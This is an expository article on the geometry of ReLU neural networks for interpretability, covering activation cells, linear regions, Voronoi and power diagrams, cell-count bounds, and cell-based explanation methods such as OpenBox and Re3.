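# Piecewise-affine geometry and Voronoi cells as tools for interpreting neural networks

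## Networks, decision boundaries and what an explanation must do

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. Training adjusts the settings until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can read its settings, but reading them explains almost nothing about why the network labels one photograph a cat and another a dog. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned and how it computes its outputs.

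Some of this research starts from the geometry of a network's input space, in which every possible input is one point. Many networks are piecewise affine, meaning that this space divides into cells with flat sides, and within each cell the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers. Some of these cells are closely related to Voronoi cells, a much older idea from geometry. Researchers hope that these simple pieces will make networks easier to understand and show where their decisions change.

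### From layers to a decision boundary

A network computes in layers. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) describes a layer as an affine map followed by an activation function. The affine map multiplies the incoming list of numbers z by a table of weights W and adds a list of biases b, which gives Wz + b. The layer then applies the activation function to each entry of the result, and each number that comes out is the value of one neuron. The classic activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

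A ReLU network can compute more than an affine map only because its neurons switch on and off. Composing two affine maps gives another affine map, so a hundred layers without activation functions could do no more than a single layer.

Suppose a neuron with two inputs computes max(2x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0). At the point (3, 1) it gives 4. At (0, 1) the sum is −2, so the neuron gives 0. The line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1 separates the inputs that switch the neuron on from those that leave it off. With thousands of inputs, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space.

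The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU. It produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. All inputs that receive the same prediction form a decision region, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same definition in terms of probabilities. A tie between lower logits does not count, so a photograph that scores 4.1 for cat and −2 for both dog and lorry is not on the boundary.

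Just before the last layer, the network represents the input by a hidden vector h, a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed. Seen from there, the boundary between cat and dog is flat, because both logits are affine in h and the tie is one linear equation:

(w_cat − w_dog) · h + (b_cat − b_dog) = 0

The decision boundary is far from flat in the input space. Balestriero and colleagues show a two-dimensional slice through the 4,096-dimensional input space of a five-layer network that classifies photographs of cats as Egyptian or tabby. The boundary there is a single hyperplane that the earlier layers have folded repeatedly, and it runs through a very large number of small cells.

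The same definitions apply to language models, where the classes are tokens (words or fragments of words) and the last layer gives one logit per token. Liang and colleagues consider a version of the language model Qwen-3 with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. If every possible reply of up to 32,768 tokens counts as a separate class, the model has roughly 10^169,790 decision regions.

### Neurons, directions and the search for other units

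Anyone who wants to explain a network must first decide what its parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidates, since the ReLU acts on each of them separately. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but many do not. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and possibly to boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

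Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use a stricter definition, which also requires that intervening on a neuron changes the behaviour associated with each concept it responds to.

The usual alternative to the neuron is the direction, a fixed weighted combination of neurons. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation in some settings, with plenty of counterexamples. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things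 that researchers call a "feature" (neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary and components of a circuit) and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In what follows, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a network that represents features as directions may need far more than d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small ReLU networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Representing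 more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference between overlapping directions.

A ReLU can separate rare features that share a dimension, with few errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, unless both features occur together and cancel out. If each occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², which is small for rare features. A linear readout of h can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

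Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, but polysemanticity can have other causes. Shi and colleagues store two features along perpendicular directions and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Every neuron then responds to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

Black and colleagues raise a further objection to directions. When they lengthened the hidden vector for a photograph of a cougar without changing its direction, the network's answer changed to cheetah. In a purely linear network, lengthening a hidden vector multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it doesn't change which class scores highest. In a ReLU network, it can switch later neurons on or off, which changes the direction's effect. No neuron switches within a cell, so a direction has the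 same effect throughout it, which is the argument for treating cells as units of explanation. Black and colleagues acknowledge that cells are "far more difficult to reason about than directions" and need to yield better predictions to justify the added difficulty.

### Four partitions with overlapping names

If we colour each address on a city map according to the fire station nearest to it in a straight line, each patch of colour is the Voronoi cell of its station, which geometers call the site. Every point on the border between two neighbouring cells is equally far from both stations, so every cell has straight sides.

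The cells of a neural network also have flat sides, as do several other objects in this field, so the literature mixes up four ways of dividing a space.

| Partition | Two points share a cell when | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation cells | the same ReLU neurons are on for both | the weights and biases of all the ReLU layers |
| Decision regions | the network predicts the same class for both | the whole network, through its highest logit |
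| Voronoi cells of the training data | the same training example is nearest to both | the training examples and the choice of distance |
| Cells of one layer's weights | the same site is nearest to both, after each site gets its own head start | the weights and biases of that layer |

The Voronoi cells of the training data are distinct from the network's activation cells and decision regions. Adding a photograph to the training set changes the Voronoi diagram, but the network's own cells stay the same until it is retrained. Retraining on the original photographs from a different random start changes the network's cells and leaves the Voronoi diagram as it was. Activation cells and decision regions also differ from each other. An input can move from one activation cell to the next and keep its predicted class. It can also change class within a cell, because two logits that are affine there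 can still cross.

Many papers use the term linear regions instead of activation cells. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set with nonzero volume on which the network is affine. A linear region can contain several activation cells if the neurons that switch between them do not affect the output.

The last row of the table overlaps with the rows above it, which explains much of the confusion. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* that a ReLU layer divides its input space into a power diagram, which is a Voronoi diagram with a weight for each center. For a hidden layer, each cell contains the inputs that produce one on-and-off pattern of the layer's neurons. For the last layer of a language model, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) show in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* that each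 cell is a decision region in the space of the last hidden layer, containing the hidden vectors for which one token has the highest logit.

Some papers leave out the head start that a token gets from its vector's length and its bias, which can change which token has the highest logit. Liang and colleagues call decision regions Voronoi cells without further conditions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) first correctly derives that, with no biases, the highest logit picks out the nearest token vector when all token vectors have the same length. Its formal definition of a "Voronoi region" then drops the equal-length requirement. For example, suppose there are no biases, "cat" has the vector (1, 0), "dog" has the vector (3, 0), and the hidden vector is (1.2, 0). The nearest token is "cat", at a distance of 0.2, but the logits are 1.2 for "cat" and 3.6 for "dog", so the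 model answers "dog". In real models the lengths vary from token to token, as Ma and Wolfinger point out, so the plain Voronoi picture is generally wrong there.

### Four tests for a geometric reading

A correct partition does not by itself explain a network. An explanation also has to meet standards, and interpretability researchers have had trouble agreeing on them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave apparently valid explanations of the same model with contradictory mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw criteria from the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, testable predictions and a causal account. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation that overlap with these criteria. For explanations based on cells, four tests cover most of what matters.

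One test of an explanation is whether it is exact. Geometry has an unusual advantage here, because a statement about a cell can hold exactly at every point in it. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) can list all the affine pieces of a network within a bounded part of its input space. However, a formula that is exact inside one cell may cover none of the inputs a user cares about. An approximate explanation can still be good, provided its error has been measured.

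An explanation must be small enough for a person to read. The full list of a network's weights is exact, but nobody learns much from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The choice of measure matters a great deal for cells because a short program can produce every cell from the weights. By the third measure, a partition into trillions of cells is therefore no more complex than the network itself, but a human reader has to judge it by the first two.

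One test of an explanation is whether its parts match meanings that people recognise. If the inputs in one cell, or in a group of neighbouring cells, have something in common, different people should be able to name it independently and agree. Barez and colleagues would measure that agreement between raters. They also warn that a network may use concepts for which people have no words, so a cell without an obvious meaning can still matter to the computation, even though it does not help anyone understand it. Seeing a meaning that is not there is at least as common a mistake as dismissing such a cell, since people readily find a theme in a handful of examples.

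A geometric reading should predict, in advance, the effect of a change to the input, such as a darker patch in a photograph, or to the network, such as switching off a neuron. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a scale that starts with the claim that some information is present in a hidden vector and ends with an account that predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Much of the evidence in interpretability sits near the bottom of that scale. Barez and colleagues suggest directly measuring how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it. A geometric reading should also outperform a simpler method, because the cells add nothing if someone who sees only the logits predicts the change just as well.

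## Activation patterns and the cells they define

An input's activation pattern records which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. All inputs with the same pattern form an activation cell, and a little algebra gives both the cell's shape and the affine map the network computes inside it.

### From a pattern to an affine map

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write a layer's pattern as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Multiplying a list of numbers by D keeps the entries with a 1 and sets the rest to zero, which is what the ReLU does to every input with this pattern. The first hidden layer, with weights W₁ and biases b₁, therefore computes

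D₁(W₁x + b₁)

A second hidden layer applies W₂, b₂ and its own matrix D₂ to this result, and the output layer applies W₃ and b₃:

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = Ax + c, where

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

A and c depend on the input only through its activation pattern, so they are the same for every input in the cell. In a deeper network, A and c contain longer products of the same kind.

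The pattern also determines the cell's shape. Inside the cell, the sum that each neuron passes to its ReLU is an affine function of the input, for the same reason that the output is. Whether the neuron is on or off fixes the sign of this sum, which gives one linear inequality per neuron. The cell is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities.

Stargalla and colleagues show that this is not circular by going through the layers in order. The inequality for a second-layer neuron contains D₁, so it is valid for inputs with the first-layer pattern in D₁. The first-layer inequalities contain no D, and any input that satisfies them has that pattern. The second-layer inequalities are therefore correct for that input, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

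If two inputs satisfy a linear inequality, so does every input on the straight line between them. Each cell is therefore a convex polytope, although some cells are unbounded and strict usage reserves the word "polytope" for bounded shapes. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that the cells are convex for every piecewise linear activation function, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero.

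Many of the inequalities are redundant. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three neurons each. One of its patterns yields six inequalities, four of which follow from the other two. The cell is the set where x > 0 and y > x, and the network's output there is −x.

### A network with four cells

A very small network is enough to show most of what cells can do:

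F(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1

A simple example is a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The first neuron switches between inactive and active at x₁ = 0 and the second at x₂ = 0, so the boundaries between cells are the coordinate axes and the cells are the four quadrants.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Cell | F on the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
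| on | off | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ − 1 |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | x₂ − 1 |
| off | off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | −1 |

The second row follows from the matrix formula. Here W₁ is the identity matrix, b₁ is zero, the output weights are (1, 1) and the output bias is −1. With only the first neuron on, D₁ has the diagonal (1, 0). Multiplying (1, 1) by D₁ gives A = (1, 0), and c is −1, so F(x) = x₁ − 1.

The same affine map applies throughout a cell, but the output usually varies. The inputs (2, −1) and (0.5, −3) both lie in the cell of the second row, and its formula gives 1 and −0.5, respectively. If the sign of F decided between two classes, these inputs would receive different predictions. The output is constant only in the last cell, because both hidden neurons output zero there.

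### Why deeper walls bend

The wall of a first-layer neuron is a hyperplane that extends across the whole input space. A second-layer neuron takes the first layer's ReLU outputs as input, so its wall is flat only within each first-layer cell.

Suppose a second-layer neuron takes F as its input and computes G(x) = ReLU(F(x)). Its wall is the set where F is zero, and the table gives its equation in each quadrant. The wall follows the vertical line x₁ = 1 up through the cell where only the first neuron is on. At (1, 0) it meets the first-layer wall x₂ = 0 and bends to follow the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1 to (0, 1). There it meets the other first-layer wall, x₁ = 0, and bends again to continue left along x₂ = 1 indefinitely. It never enters the cell where both first-layer neurons are off, because F is −1 throughout that cell. The new wall cuts each of the other three cells in two, so the network now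 has seven cells.

The pieces of the wall join up for a reason that holds in every ReLU network. Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, shows that when an input crosses an earlier neuron's wall, the equation of the later wall changes by a multiple of the earlier neuron's own equation:

new equation = old equation + λ × (equation of the earlier wall)

λ comes from the weights between the earlier neuron and the later one. In the example, crossing x₂ = 0 changes x₁ − 1 = 0 into (x₁ − 1) + 1 · x₂ = 0, so λ is 1. The added term is zero on the earlier wall, so both equations have the same solutions there. The later wall therefore bends where it crosses the earlier one but stays connected. If λ is zero, it stays straight.

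A wall with enough bends can close on itself. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network whose three first-layer neurons cut the plane into seven cells. The wall of its single second-layer neuron is a ring of six segments that passes through the six outer cells and surrounds the seventh. A single neuron's wall can also consist of several separate pieces, so the inputs on one side of it may lie in separate regions that have little in common.

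### Walls that leave the function unchanged

Now suppose that the first layer of F gains a third neuron, ReLU(x₁ − 0.3), with an output weight of zero:

F(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 0 · ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) − 1

The function is unchanged, but the neuron still switches on and off, so it adds a wall at x₁ = 0.3 and a third entry to every pattern. The wall splits two of the four quadrants, which makes six cells. Two of the eight combinations of on and off never occur, since x₁ cannot be both above 0.3 and below zero. Moving the wall from 0.3 to 5 would change the patterns of many inputs without changing any outputs.

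The partition into cells therefore depends on the weights, not only on the function. Linear regions depend only on the function, so F has four of them with or without the extra neuron. Two inputs on opposite sides of x₁ = 0.3 can have different patterns but the same formula, so a difference in patterns doesn't imply that the network treats the inputs differently. No one could find this boundary from the outputs alone.

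A wall can also vanish even when every weight is nonzero. For any number u, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so two neurons that switch at the same place can cancel each other's kinks and leave a straight line. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives the exact rule for networks with one hidden layer. Each neuron that switches at a wall contributes its output weight times the length of its input weight vector. These contributions add up to the change in the function's slope across the wall, so the wall has no effect if they sum to zero. In a classifier with several logits, the sum must be zero for every logit.

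In a deeper network, a first-layer wall can also have no effect on the output where a later neuron is off. G's only second-layer neuron is off wherever F is zero or negative, so G is zero there. That area contains one whole quadrant and part of each of the other three, and G stays zero across the first-layer walls that run through it. Four of G's seven cells therefore merge into one linear region, which gives G four linear regions in total.

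The merged region of G happens to be convex, but that of ReLU(−F(x)) is not. This function has the same walls as G and is zero where F is zero or positive. Three cells merge into a single linear region, which contains (2, −3) and (−3, 2) but not their midpoint, (−0.5, −0.5). Zhang, Naitzat and Lim (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the linear regions of ReLU networks are generally not convex. They show that such a network is the difference of two convex piecewise linear functions. The linear regions of this difference need not be convex, even though those of the two functions are. For instance, ReLU(−F) is the difference ReLU(F) − F.

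Grillo and Montúfar prove that activation cells and linear regions coincide exactly when the affine map changes across every piece of wall. For generic weights, the map changes across a wall wherever each layer after the first has at least one neuron on. "Generic" excludes only weights that satisfy certain exact equations, such as an output weight equal to zero. Weights drawn at random almost never satisfy them, but zeros are more likely after pruning, a common way to shrink a network by setting some of its weights to zero. Hanin and Rolnick had already shown that, for generic weights, most cells lie in different linear regions, so the number of cells is usually close to the number of regions.

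*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis of trained networks in which many linear regions were locally redundant because their affine functions were similar. A boundary between such regions can be real by Grillo and Montúfar's criterion but have little effect on the output.

Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "region" in the literature, two of which depend on the weights and four only on the function the network computes. The count can change with the definition. Their example network of six neurons has seven activation cells, or five if cells must have area, since two of the seven are half-lines. Dividing the plane into convex pieces with one affine function on each takes at least four pieces, and the network has only three linear regions. Stargalla and colleagues also traced errors in earlier work to such differences, including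 an algorithm that counts a different kind of region from the one its paper defines.

### How many cells there are

With one hidden layer, the number of cells is a classical result about hyperplanes. If m hyperplanes cut an n-dimensional space and none of them are parallel or meet in some other special way, the number of pieces is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. For the two walls of F in the plane, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A visualisation by the trading firm Jane Street shows a layer of eight neurons with two inputs. Eight neurons could in principle have 2⁸ = 256 patterns, but only 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 of them occur, because lines in a plane cannot cross in enough ways to produce the rest.

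Adding depth can increase the number of cells much faster than adding width. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Guido Montúfar and colleagues explained this in terms of folding. A layer can map several parts of its input space onto the same set of outputs, much as folding a sheet of paper lays one half over the other. Any boundary that a later layer adds within that set then appears in each of those parts of the input space.

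With one input, two neurons per layer are enough to make a fold. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it folds the right half of the interval onto the left half. Applying it a second time gives two peaks and four linear pieces, and each further layer doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons with one input can produce at most 21.

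The tutorial *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) states the general bound. With n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, the largest possible number of linear regions grows at least as fast as

(n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) · n^(n₀)

Each additional layer multiplies this expression by (n/n₀)^(n₀). With n₀ = 4 inputs and n = 16 neurons per layer, the factor is 4⁴ = 256.

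This bound describes the most favourable weights, and networks in practice do not come close to it. Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of cells for random weights and found that depth hardly affects it. A network with N neurons and d inputs has about N^d/d! cells, however the neurons are arranged in layers. A neuron adds many cells only if its weighted sum crosses zero many times as the input moves. This requires very steep slopes, or slopes and a bias that fit together precisely. Random weights rarely produce either, and training does not seem to produce them easily. Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper limit on the average number of cells per unit of volume, with a constant that depends on the slopes and biases. The N^d/d! formula for the whole space is a heuristic, which their experiments support.

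The theorem does not guarantee that the slopes stay moderate during training, so Hanin and Rolnick also tested tasks in which extra cells should help. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The formula gives 96²/2 = 4,608 cells, and the networks started near that number. Memorising more points increased the number of cells, but only by a small factor, and with the largest set of points the networks essentially failed to learn. Changing the learning rate or the starting scale of the weights did not affect the result much.

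Later counts agree surprisingly well with the formula. Gaines and Bi trained networks on artificial data with three clusters and listed every cell. The table shows their average cell counts for networks with four inputs and 16 neurons per layer, next to N⁴/4!.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | Cells counted by Gaines and Bi | N⁴/4! |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2,517 | 2,731 |
| 2 | 32 | 42,243 | 43,691 |
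| 3 | 48 | about 223,000 | 221,184 |
| 4 | 64 | about 624,000 | 699,051 |

The second layer multiplied the number of cells by about 17, the third by about 5 and the fourth by about 3, all far below the factor of 256 in the worst-case bound. The formula is less accurate with five inputs. For the largest network, it gives 8.9 million cells, while Gaines and Bi counted 5 million.

Even "surprisingly few" activation patterns can be a very large number. The count grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. If the inputs outnumber the neurons, the formula in Hanin and Rolnick's theorem becomes 2^N, where N is the number of neurons. For 96 neurons, that is about 8 × 10²⁸. Nobody can read that many patterns, so any explanation that uses cells has to select a few of them or group them. A total for the whole space also does not show how dense the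 cell walls are around a particular input. Local complexity estimates that density.

Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions. It is therefore at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, a problem for which no fast general method is known. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard. Their proof converts a logical formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere except close to inputs that make the formula true. The network has a second linear region exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast test for a second region would also determine whether the formula has a solution.

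The corresponding question about activation cells is trivial, since a network has more than one cell as soon as one first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. It is harder to tell whether the walls between cells have any effect on the function the network computes. By a similar argument, Stargalla and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast general test can determine whether two networks with at least two hidden layers compute the same function. Researchers who find different cells in two such networks may therefore have no fast way to tell whether the functions also differ.

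These results concern the worst case, and small networks remain manageable. Gaines and Bi search for cells starting from the pattern of any input. For each neuron, they solve a small optimisation problem to check whether its wall borders the current cell. If it does, flipping that neuron's entry gives the pattern of a neighbouring cell, and the search continues from there. For two networks with 128 neurons each, one with eight inputs and one with ten, they stopped after 8 million cells.

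### Neighbours and routes between cells

For almost all weights, each flat side of a cell borders exactly one neighbour, and the activation patterns of the two cells differ in a single neuron. Gaines and Bi proved that the average number of neighbours is at most 2d, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. An infinite chessboard reaches this bound, since d is 2 and each square has four neighbours. The four cells of F have two neighbours each, and the seven cells of G have an average of 18/7, or about 2.6.

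Gaines and Bi prove this by counting pieces of wall. Each piece separates two cells, so the average number of neighbours is twice the number of pieces divided by the number of cells. They build the partition one neuron at a time and show that the number of pieces is never more than d times the number of cells. G, for example, has nine pieces and seven cells.

In the networks with four inputs, where the limit is 8, the average number of sides rose from 7.32 with one hidden layer to 7.85 with four. The largest of these networks has 64 neurons and so gives 64 inequalities for each cell, but describing a cell takes only the ones that form its sides, on average fewer than eight. For images of 784 pixels, the limit is 1,568 sides, and the equation of each side can have 784 coefficients, so even a single cell of an image classifier can be too complicated to read.

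Gaines and Bi also measured how far apart cells can be by counting the walls crossed on the shortest route between each pair of cells and looking for the largest count. Their upper bound on this count grows with the width and depth of the network but not with the number of inputs. For networks with four layers of 16 neurons, they estimated a maximum of about 76 crossings with four inputs and 71 with five, although the networks with five inputs had eight times as many cells.

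Both estimates are larger than 64, the number of neurons, so some of these routes must cross the same bent wall more than once. A common shortcut measures the distance between two inputs by counting the neurons that differ between their patterns. This count misses any neuron that switches on and then off again along the route.

Training examples tend to lie in cells with more neighbours than average. Gaines and Bi trained networks on handwritten digits, small photographs and Californian house prices, then found the cells containing 10,000 randomly chosen training examples from each dataset. For the two image classifiers, they analysed only the last layers, which received hidden vectors of five and ten numbers. In all three networks, the cells that contained examples tended to have more than 2d neighbours. Two of the three searches were incomplete, but the comparison is still valid because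 the average over all cells cannot exceed 2d. The cells that matter for real predictions are therefore likely to be more complicated than most.

Gaines and Bi cannot yet fully explain this. They found that cells with training examples were more likely than other cells to extend to infinity in the two classifiers, but less likely to in the network that predicted house prices. They suggest that a classifier may need most of its walls in the space between the classes, which would leave many of the examples in the large outer cells.

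## Explaining one prediction by the affine map of its cell

Several research groups explain a network's prediction for an input using the affine map, Ax + c, that the network computes in the input's activation cell. They argue that people can understand the prediction because the network is a linear classifier inside the cell, and people can understand a linear classifier from its weights.

### Testing the argument

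It follows from algebra that the network is a linear classifier inside the cell. According to *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), a single forward pass can compute the map with little extra work. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) identifies each row of A as the gradient of one output, which lists how fast that output changes as each input changes. An ordinary gradient calculation therefore gives the same weights without using cells. The cell adds the constant c and the exact limits within which the formula holds.

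A linear classifier's weights can be hard to interpret. They depend on units, so recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds makes its weight a thousand times larger. Adding the same vector to every row of A also changes the weights, but it shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A large weight for "cat" at some pixel therefore means little if "dog" has the same weight there. The difference between the two rows is more informative, but a person can only take it in if the inputs are few or form a clear picture.

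The weights of a cell's affine map describe how the network's output changes with its input, so they explain a prediction only for changes that keep the input inside that cell.

### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gave the first full statement of this approach, in a method called OpenBox. OpenBox goes through the training examples one at a time and records each activation pattern. When a pattern is new, it multiplies out the layers to get A and c, and writes down the linear inequalities that define the cell. It then removes redundant inequalities. The result is a list of linear classifiers, each with the polytope in which it applies. The row of A for a class gives what Chu and colleagues call the decision features of that class.

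Chu and colleagues require an interpretation to be "exact", meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and "consistent", meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations. Their method, OpenBox, is exact. For consistency, they prove only that all inputs in the same cell get the same explanation, which doesn't cover similar inputs in different cells.

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an input. They used two networks, each with only ten hidden neurons, that classified pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. One network separated ankle boots from bags, and the other separated coats from pullovers. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME's predictions were somewhat off for boots and bags and far off for coats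 and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

Chu and colleagues measured consistency by comparing the weights for each image with those for its nearest neighbour. OpenBox gave both weights exactly the same direction for about half of the images, and LIME scored lower throughout. But for the other half, OpenBox's explanation changed between nearest neighbours, even in such a small network.

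In another experiment, setting the pixels with the highest OpenBox weights to zero changed the predictions more than setting those with the highest LIME weights to zero. This is evidence that OpenBox's weights predict the effect of an intervention. But the gradient of the same logit would have identified the same pixels, so the experiment shows the advantage of an exact gradient over LIME and provides little evidence about cells.

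Drawn as pictures, the weights for boots and bags highlighted recognisable parts, such as the heel of a boot, but those for coats and pullovers were cluttered. Chu and colleagues then trained new networks whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. The new pictures were much clearer, with the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover standing out, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%.

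This remedy changes the network rather than the explanation. In each new network, nearly all the training images fell in one cell, so the network was almost linear on those images and that cell's weights summarized it well. The largest cell contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images in the network for coats and pullovers, and 7,988 of 8,000 in the one for boots and bags. Ordinary logistic regression was already 99.7% accurate on the boots and bags task.

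### Re3

ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3) applies the same algebra to one input at a time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) present it as an alternative to OpenBox that needs less computation. The saving is smaller than they suggest, because OpenBox visits only the cells that contain training examples, while they describe it as listing every cell. Re3 adds a contribution for each feature and statistics about the cells.

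A feature's contribution to a logit is its weight times its value, and these contributions plus the constant add up to the logit exactly. Barua and colleagues also use the derivative of softmax to calculate contributions to the predicted probability. These are not exact, because softmax is nonlinear, although Barua and colleagues say they are. For example, if there are two classes and no constants, and one logit leads by 4, the leading class has a probability of 0.98. This is 0.48 above even odds, but the contributions add up to only 0.07.

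Barua and colleagues tested Re3 on five tabular datasets, covering iris flowers, wheat seeds, phone motion sensors, a health survey about diabetes, and spam. The networks had one to three hidden layers and at most 28 hidden neurons. Re3 reproduced every prediction, which is mathematically guaranteed. Barua and colleagues also compared Re3 with LIME and with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

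Re3's ranking of the features never changed across 50 repetitions with different random seeds. On the spam data, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.09 for LIME and 0.51 for SHAP. Re3 has no random step, so its ranking was bound to stay the same. The test doesn't show whether two similar emails would get similar explanations.

Averaged over the test set, Re3's feature rankings agreed fairly well with SHAP's, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 1, so someone who only wants to know which features matter overall gains little from the exact method.

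### The jump at a wall

Consider again the small network F(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1, and two inputs on either side of the wall x₂ = 0.

| Input | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.01) | (1, 1) | 0.21 |
| (1.2, −0.01) | (1, 0) | 0.20 |

The two inputs are almost the same, and so are their outputs, but only one of the explanations gives x₂ a nonzero weight. Moving the inputs closer to the wall would shrink the difference in output towards zero but leave the difference in weights unchanged.

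The example is typical, because the affine map changes across most walls, as *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) also notes. Chu and colleagues criticise earlier methods because two images that look the same can get very different explanations, but their own method has the same problem near a wall.

The jump is accurate for tiny changes in x₂, which have no effect just below the wall but do have one just above it. But people rarely ask about tiny changes. If x₂ rises by 1, the output rises by 1 from the first input and by 0.99 from the second, while the weights imply rises of 1 and 0. The second explanation is therefore badly wrong for a change of ordinary size, even though it is exact within its cell.

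Contributions can also change sharply across a wall. In the example, the contribution of x₂ changes only from 0.01 to 0, because the wall lies at x₂ = 0. If the second neuron is ReLU(x₂ − 5) instead, the wall moves to x₂ = 5. At (1.2, 5.01) the output is again 0.21, with x₂ contributing 5.01 and a constant of −6. At (1.2, 4.99) the output is 0.20, with x₂ contributing nothing and a constant of −1. The contribution of x₂ drops by about 5, and the rise in the constant offsets almost all of the drop.

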